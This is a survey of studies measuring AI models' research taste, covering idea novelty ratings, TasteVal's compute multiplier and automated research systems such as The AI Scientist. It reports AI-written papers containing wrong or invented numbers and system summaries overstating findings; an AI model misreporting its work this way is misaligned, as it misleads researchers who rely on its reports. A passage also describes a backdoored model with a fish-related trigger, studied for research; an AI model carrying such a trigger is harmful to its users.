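The agent's lead in novelty was significant in all three statistical tests. The ideas that the model chose also led overall, but not significantly in any of the tests. The experts were also not at their best, as 37 of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

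In the same study, Si and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tell the ideas that reviewers rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split the reviewers into two groups, one group's ratings predicted the other's with only 56.1% accuracy. Because the reviewers agreed so little, no judge could have scored very high against their ratings.

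The model scored much higher on published decisions. It picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time from pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that had been rewritten as proposals. It may have seen some of those papers in training. Reviewers also agree with one another more often on such submissions than on the new ideas (71.9% by the split-group measure). So the model's near-chance score on new ideas is only weak evidence that it judged worse than an average reviewer.

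The hand-picked ideas are better evidence of a weakness in judging ideas. The researcher and the model chose from the same pool but agreed on only 17 of 49 ideas, and the researcher's choices scored slightly higher on every measure. This suggests that the agent had produced better ideas than the ones it selected, though this conclusion relies on one person's choices.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

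Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas from the first study by having 43 researchers carry out one each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the agent had written 24. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

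| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the scores of the agent's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures, and ended up lower. The final gap is less certain, because none of the four differences is significant when each idea counts once. Three are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The evidence supports the conclusion that the agent's advantage disappeared, but doesn't settle whether the experts' ideas were better.

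The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, many assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements. After execution, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Some of the agent's plans were also unrealistic. Six called for human evaluation, such as having native speakers rate answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

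Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the agent's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Any test that uses expert ratings of proposals may therefore be a poor guide to how the research would turn out. But all these ideas were about prompting, where an experiment takes months at most and a method either improves the score or doesn't. Experts may be better or worse at judging longer projects.

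### Agreement with safety researchers

Later tests used newer models as judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that pass a test fail against new attacks. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

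At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The estimate uses scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher, and sometimes a different person scored each proposal in a pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same person had scored both proposals.

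Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of the 19 models, at 60%. The 95% intervals extend about 10 percentage points either way, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is fairly clear, but its lead over other models is not. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% roughly half the time. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time, which suggests more than luck.

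Part of the shortfall came from pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but 60% overall, so it must have judged only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs correctly, which is well below chance. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. Their written reasons relied on the question in 42% of same-question pairs, and when Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Training to follow instructions is a plausible cause of this focus, since in most tasks an answer that ignores the question is a bad one.

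Expert preference is an uncertain standard. The researchers' discussions show why they disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. An experiment might settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

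The filter removes much of this noise, but it also removes the pairs on which experts were unsure or saw only a small difference. The test would therefore exclude most proposals whose value only one or two people can see. A model that scored 77% would match the clear preferences of a small group of safety researchers. This would make it useful for screening out weak proposals, but wouldn't show that it could recognise a good but unpopular one.

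### Predicting the authors' next step

Published papers often end with what their authors think should come next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) compared models' choices with these recommendations. The models read the goal and main results of a recent machine-learning paper and chose between two next steps, one recommended by that paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper.

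In one example, a project had trained agents to search biomedical papers. The authors' next step was to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations from paper to paper. They could instead have let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Both options are sensible, and Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as the correct one.

The test had 80 pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw each pair in both orders. A model counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their direction both times, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The eight models, which included GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. They chose the alternative both times on 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and on the rest their choice changed with the order.

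Ten people tried 23 of the pairs, in one order only, and chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers (61.1%). To compare the models with these people, we can count half of the pairs on which the order changed a model's choice as agreeing with the authors' direction. Every model would then score between about 54% and 76%. The human sample is too small and too different for a firm comparison, but it doesn't suggest that the models were worse than people.

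The simple rule of choosing whichever direction is closer to the paper in wording and topic beats them all, matching the authors' answer in 64 of the 80 pairs (80%). A high score could therefore reflect an ability to recognize continuity and have little to do with taste. Authors may also keep their best ideas to themselves, or list a next step mainly because a reviewer would expect it.

The models' disagreements with the researchers are more informative than their scores. On 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative, so the models partly share their preferences. The most frequent disagreements were over whether to build better data or infrastructure or to develop a new method, and the models sometimes favoured one and sometimes the other. They showed a clearer tendency to prefer scaling up or generalising existing work when the researchers had proposed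 a new method or an application. Most of these choices stayed the same when the prompt was reworded, even when it asked the model to predict what the original researchers would do. If the models had known the researchers' preference and merely disagreed with it, that prompt should have changed more of their answers.

### Comparing proposals with the papers of 2026

A whole field's later work is a broader standard for judging ideas than what one group of authors says. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write proposals based on the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in the same areas from January to August 2026.

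A language model summarised each document in five parts, which were the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which parts matched. Rare matches count for more. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on a given part, that part has the weight

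w = −log₂ p

In machine-learning systems, for example, 28% of papers share their problem with another paper, so the problem gets a weight of 1.8. Only 4% share their approach, so the approach gets a weight of 4.6. A paper therefore scores about 27% if its problem and motivation appear among the proposals but its approach and plan do not.

The human level, measured by comparing the 2026 papers with one another in the same way, was 13.6% in that area. On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Increasing the number of proposals up to 17-fold raised the scores only slightly. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but none of the leading models of late 2026, so these figures may understate what the strongest models can do.

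The agents found the problems more easily than the solutions. One problem in the 2026 papers concerned models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which work on each word. Loading the experts from slower memory takes time. The human paper's solution was to retrain the component that selects the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent proposed the same thing. Another proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding software to predict which experts it would need and load them early. The second proposal isn't obviously worse, but it counts as a miss because it doesn't match the paper's approach.

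The main objection to the method is that a good idea nobody else had would score nothing for originality. The results give this objection some support, because similarity to later work was a poor guide to which model wrote better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers.

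Zhong and colleagues tested the objection in a blinded review. Eleven reviewers read 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026. Half of the documents had a match in the other group.

| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 74 | 69 | 50 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| Papers with no match | 76 | 72 | 49 |
| Proposals with no match | 61 | 47 | 38 |

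The proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest in all three columns. The researchers conclude that these were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. That is probably right for the typical proposal, although matched and unmatched proposals differ by only about one point in overall rating. They differ in whether reviewers expected them to work, and the Stanford results give reason to distrust such expectations.

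The comparison also favours the papers, because only their ideas had already held up when carried out. The blinding was imperfect too. Reviewers thought 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and that suspicion may have lowered the proposals' scores.

Averages also reveal little about exceptional ideas. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and took it for a human paper. A search for new directions can succeed even if only one proposal in a hundred is excellent, as long as someone can pick it out.

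### Citations and the influence of finished papers

Picking out a good finished paper is easier than picking out a good proposal, because the paper's abstract reports the results. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict from their titles and abstracts which of two papers had more citations. Each of the 720,341 training pairs matched papers from the same field and period. During reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a pair and received a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

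Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted only if the model was right with the two papers shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in its training pairs. When given two ICLR submissions, it correctly predicted which had the higher review scores 88.5% of the time, so it had learned something that citations and reviewers' opinions have in common.

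These scores are far higher than the 60% on the safety proposals, but the tasks differ in ways that could explain the gap. Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in citations. The abstracts also described work from many groups, while a single model had written all the safety proposals and earlier filtering had removed the weakest of them.

Citation counts also depend on fashion. In one published example, the model compared a paper on a training algorithm with one on generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, because such methods stay useful for longer and because of what it called "citation momentum". Both are sensible reasons to expect a paper to be popular. Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of the venue and network effects more than quality.

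Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection. They tested the model on 541 pairs linked to the same senior researcher and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so famous names and popular subjects can't account for all of the improvement. Neither control removes the effect of fashion within a topic, and a paper that the field ignored for ten years before recognising its importance would still count as the worse one. Some researchers instead measure how quickly citations accumulate, which gives an answer sooner but penalises late recognition even more.

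The team also used a smaller version of the judge as the reward when training a model to propose ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, and given the Stanford study, a higher rating for an unexecuted idea is weak evidence that it is better.

### Telling sound results from unsound ones

A result can be influential and wrong, so soundness needs to be tested separately. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that, compared with expert reviewers, language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty in their reviews. We might expect these models to be good at finding errors.

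Attention to validity doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study by Ho and colleagues which found that language models are strongly biased toward approving research proposals as sound. Overall accuracy can hide such a bias. If 80 of 100 proposals are sound, a judge that approves all 100 is right 80% of the time but catches none of the 20 unsound ones. The bias is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because the agent would go ahead with a flawed experiment and then have to notice the flaw in its own results.

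### Ranking their own experiments

An agent that directs its own research has to judge its own ideas as well as other people's. Kanke tested this in October 2026 with six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents chose their own questions, unlike in TasteVal, a test from the same period that gives the model a fixed task.

1. An agent read a language-processing paper from August or September 2026, along with its code, and proposed five small experiments.
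2. For each one it named a result in advance, such as an improvement of at least 5 percentage points, and gave the probability of getting it. It also ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing.
3. A separate agent carried out every experiment, including those at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Three language models checked the work and rated the value of each experiment.

Each model did this for seven papers, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way the judges considered non-obvious. Agents often had the same idea. One paper on faster text generation has an appendix arguing that its method is correct. In all eight of their attempts at this paper, the four larger models wrote down the same check of that argument as their first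 experiment.

The agents were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written first. Agents may tend to write their best idea first, so that the order already reflects some judgement and the later ranking adds little. A fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions chose about as well. Its forecasts were also about as accurate as the agent's, so reading and searching had not measurably improved the agent's forecasts.

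Scoring agents by whether their predicted results occur would encourage the wrong experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, but in their sound experiments the predicted result occurred 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Stricter thresholds explain part of the difference. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis, and the judges read all four results as support for it. Three agents had required a difference of 5 points and found it, while the fourth had required 8 and did not.

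This study relies on other language models to judge value, and two of those judges were also among the six models tested. Trehan and Chopra found that models share some preferences that human authors do not, so agreement between an agent and these judges could partly reflect a common bias. Running every experiment removes the need to predict the results, but someone still has to judge whether those results were worth obtaining.

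## Choosing the next experiment

When a project has a numerical goal, such as lowering a model's error, we can judge a researcher's choice of experiments by how quickly the score improves, without rating each experiment separately. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared language models with experts this way in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test gives everyone the same problems, so it measures only design and interpretation.

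### How TasteVal works

The test separates choosing experiments from programming them.

1. The tested model reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. The software blocks it from running experiment code.
2. A second model writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU, used for training AI models) and reports what happened. It may not suggest ideas or draw conclusions, and a monitoring model checks its reports for both.
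3. The tested model reads the report, which includes a score on practice data, and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total. Thinking uses no GPU time. The final score comes from separate data, and the tested model never sees its results on those.

Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code in every run, including those directed by people, so differences in programming skill should not affect the comparison.

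The eight tasks all come from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that they don't end up in training data, but they published one they had decided not to use. It provides about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from which the researcher selects 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average error, with every language counting equally. Chinese has 1.47 billion tokens in the pool and Zulu only 12 million. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means going through the Zulu text more than four times. Later experiments could test whether filtering out spam or repeating Zulu less often lowers the error.

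For the human baseline, 24 experts attempted one task each, with the same budget and the same coding model. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a stricter standard than the average expert's performance, since all six of a model's runs count toward its result.

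### The compute multiplier

The main measure compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need for the same result:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long the expert and the model took to reach the final score of the weaker run. The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead ends its 40 hours at a score the expert had reached after 4, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

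This comparison works poorly for a model far from the experts' level. For example, a very weak model may never match even the expert's first attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results to the human scale. They also report a final score that ignores speed, where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1.

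| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

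GPT-4's multiplier implies that an expert could match its 40-hour result in a little over an hour. Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' level.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since then. Final scores show no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

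The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach 1. A model that ends its 40 hours at 0.9 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25, while one that ends at 1 has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better score quadruples the multiplier. This effect may account for part of the acceleration, since the leading models passed the experts' level during the same months. The saving in GPU time is real, but doubling the multiplier doesn't mean the solution is twice as good.

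The estimates are imprecise because there are only eight tasks. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the test includes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one task, leaving seven. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier, though the fast part of the trend covers only about nine months.

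### Clear scores, chance results and money

TasteVal's tasks suit an agent that learns by trial and error, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random noise. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by removing the practice data and the scoring function. The models knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder versions, and they might have done worse on them too.

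The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people typically changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

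Success on these tasks did not require invention. A language model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component absent from the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, as 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known component.

The difference in cost makes the comparison harder, since an average run cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, most of it salary. Agents might do better with a larger budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no gain.

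A larger budget might help experts too. On RE-Bench, people gained more than agents from each additional hour, so a longer TasteVal could favour the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear evidence of this in the score curves, but they stopped every run at 40 GPU hours. They also did not test a team of experts, or one expert with weeks to prepare.

### Predicting results

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given the earlier results from the same run. Always predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' average errors were about halfway between these two values.

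Records of past experiments seem to improve predictions more than a better language model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models rank proposed changes to a small model's training by how much each would help. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the real results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one.

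- Without records of earlier experiments, the models scored between −0.36 and 0.62.
- With records, they scored between 0.64 and 0.90, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them.
- Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score only from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

Records from other training setups helped too, but less. Using them well takes some understanding of the setup. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights, would improve the model Nanochat, because similar changes had helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model with no records predicted almost exactly how much worse it would get.

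Some of what looks like taste may therefore be experience with similar experiments. An agent in TasteVal gains such experience during the run, but the agents in Kanke's study had to forecast before any of their experiments ran. This may help explain why reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts.

### When a researcher goes off course

Everyday research seldom has a single score to improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from January to March 2026. In these sessions, Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had chosen a direction that led the work astray before it recovered. It showed Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could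 see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the better step 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. The difference amounts to about 17 moments.

Comparing a model with people only at moments when the people chose badly favours the model. Suppose a person and a model each independently choose a good step half the time. Over all moments, the model does better in 25% of cases, the person does better in 25%, and they tie in the rest. If we keep only the moments when the person chose badly, the model does better in 50% of cases and never does worse.

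Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's step was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A strong step leaves little room for improvement, so this set favours the person. If every moment belonged to one of the two sets, and both percentages applied to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to go astray about 68% of the time for the model to win half of all comparisons. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers.

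The judge also knew the result of the person's step but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. A plausible suggestion can therefore look better than a known mistake, even if it would have wasted just as much time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage because all the models were tested on the same moments.

### Predicting a paper's follow-up experiments

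In another test from 2026, seven models received only the main finding of each of four recent AI safety papers and had to propose the hidden experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 counted a hidden experiment as found if a proposal varied the same factor, even if it predicted the opposite result.

The number of hidden experiments found depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, the models found all eight from the easiest paper but only two of the seven from the hardest. Newer models had no clear advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more experiments on average than Claude Fable 5 for each of the four papers, though each average comes from only four attempts.

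The hardest paper described a model trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The model behaved well in standard tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The tested models proposed changing the proportions of the mixture and adding safety training afterwards, both of which the researchers had done. The tested models missed the other five experiments, which all concerned an existing technique where the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it without such a prompt. Their score of two out of seven was therefore low mostly because they didn't connect this technique to the problem, which counted as five misses. Some of their other proposals were sensible, such as asking an outside tester to find the fish trigger without seeing the training data.

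One reader commented that the check for memorised papers was faulty, because it had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that appeared about two months after the model's release. The designers agreed that the check was poor. The reader doubted that any model had memorised the papers, so didn't think this error alone undermined the results. The reader was more concerned that the samples were small and that the prompts might not have brought out the models' best ideas. The reader also pointed out that many papers don't consist of a main finding followed by supporting experiments, and that the research could reasonably have gone in several directions. A fairer version would ask only for experiments that are necessary to establish the main claim.

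The agents in Kanke's study often proposed routine extensions. Models given only the paper had listed 44% of the agents' experiments as obvious follow-ups, and only 5% of the experiments opened a direction that the paper merely suggested. But the less obvious experiments that went beyond the paper were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the others.

### Results and opinions as standards

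Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts on TasteVal. But even the best model in *TASTE*, the test of safety proposals, matched researchers' clear preferences less often than another researcher probably would. The tests used different experts and fields, but the larger difference is in the model's task.

In TasteVal, someone has already found a problem worth solving, checked that one GPU is enough to make progress on it, and written a scoring function. But a model judging safety proposals has to decide which questions matter. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the practice data and the scoring function, the multipliers of both models they tested fell by more than half, although with only four tasks this could be chance.

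When results come quickly, a mistake also wastes little time. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, or one for every 1.7 hours of GPU time, and could learn from each. A judge of proposals, by contrast, makes a single prediction and gets no chance to correct it. If only one idea in four works, ten independent ideas still have a 94% chance of including at least one that does. A model with ordinary foresight can therefore do well by trying many ideas and keeping those that work.

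The tests also treat disagreement with experts differently. TasteVal gives full credit to an odd idea if it lowers the error, whereas a model loses a point in TASTE for preferring a proposal that the experts underrate. The Stanford study found that ratings of proposals poorly predicted how the projects turned out, so some of the models' apparent mistakes in TASTE may be the experts' mistakes.

Results are a better standard than agreement with people when they are available, but many research questions don't produce a clear result in time to score a test. Anthropic therefore used a model's agreement with people as its main measure in TASTE. TasteVal avoids this difficulty by choosing problems with measurable answers, so its compute multiplier doesn't measure how well a model would choose the problem itself.

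## Complete research projects run by agents

In a complete research project, an agent chooses a question, designs and runs the experiments, writes a paper and decides whether the result is worth reporting. Judging the outcome is harder than in TasteVal, because no score determines whether a paper is good. Researchers have tried judging these projects with automated reviewers, conference reviewers, code inspection and, in one study, people who had already spent months on the same question.

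### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the best-known early system in 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turns a small piece of research code into finished papers.

1. People supply a template, which is code that trains a small model within minutes, along with one or two example ideas.
2. The language model proposes new ideas and rates each for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.
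3. A programming assistant edits the template and runs the experiment. After each result it takes notes and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
4. The model writes the paper section by section from these notes and looks for papers to cite.
5. GPT-4o reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and returns a score and a decision.

Lu and colleagues ran four models on three topics: diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step), small language models, and grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new data long after it has learned its training data. Each model produced 154 ideas, including the examples. The last three columns give the average review score.

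| Model | Completed papers | Diffusion | Language models | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 3.82 | 4.05 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 3.70 | 3.25 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 90 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.00 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote any paper that reached a score of about 6, the average for accepted NeurIPS papers. Lu and colleagues also preferred its papers when they read them. A paper cost about $10 to $15.

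These scores are only as reliable as the automated reviewer. On 500 submissions to the ICLR conference, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 65%, close to the 66% for human reviewers in a NeurIPS experiment. However, it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for people, and GPT-4o may have seen some of the submissions in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers, was a much worse reviewer. It accepted 95% of the rejected papers before the researchers raised its acceptance threshold.

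### An outside test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system with GPT-4o to reduce the energy use of software that recommends films. The system rated all ten of its ideas as novel, along with the two examples the researchers had supplied. One of the ten, training on very small batches of data, is a well-known technique. The system's search for earlier work seems to have relied on matching keywords, so it missed papers that describe the same idea in other words.

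Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers on the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper cited five sources, most of them old. Beel and colleagues compare the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. But they also call the degree of automation remarkable, since each paper cost about $6 and took 3.5 hours of human work.

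This was a small test with one template and one dataset, and GPT-4o was not the strongest model available for the system. But the problem with novelty probably extends beyond GPT-4o, since in Lu and colleagues' runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 146 of its 154 ideas as novel.

The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. It also rejected nine of the ten human-written papers that Beel and colleagues gave it, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

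### A paper that passed peer review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a second version of the system that no longer needs a template. It writes many variants of an experiment's code, arranges them in a tree and continues from those that perform best. This search was meant to correct the short-sighted experiments of the first version.

Sakana AI submitted three papers from this system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The human reviewers did not know which papers were machine-written. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and above 55% of the papers by people. The company withdrew it, as it had planned from the start. The other two did not reach that threshold, and none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

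One acceptance is weak evidence about the system's usual work. According to The Point, people helped pick out its most promising outputs. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of getting in, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three such papers will be accepted.

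### Findings that survived expert checks

A reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether the code did what the paper describes. For *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts inspect the code as well. Their system, which also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combined ideas from 57 recent papers with a library of short code examples. It made five independent attempts at each of 50 ideas and compared the results, because the same plan often led to different programs.

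The preprint *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that reported 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers read the reports, and the researchers checked the code and tried to replicate the results. After these checks, six discoveries appeared to be at least minimally sound and incrementally new. Someone who had trusted the system's own summaries would have accepted the other 13 as well. The system failed to carry out 59% of the experiments it had planned, and finding a false result in its code took a great deal of human effort.

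People had also made success more likely before any experiment ran. They chose the source papers, selected the most interesting hypotheses to test from a large pool the system had generated, and wrote two or three sentences of advice on each. Without that advice, the number of findings that passed fell by about a third.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a much stronger model on a more demanding task. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each submission's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question. Since neither study was public, the agent couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

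- The first question was whether a language model's persona can be broken down into separate traits, measured, and controlled by changing the model's weights. The answer had to include a test of whether the traits affect some behaviour the agent had not trained directly.
- The second concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the model less accurate but stays silent when the data have changed harmlessly. The method also had to depend on something special about this type of model.

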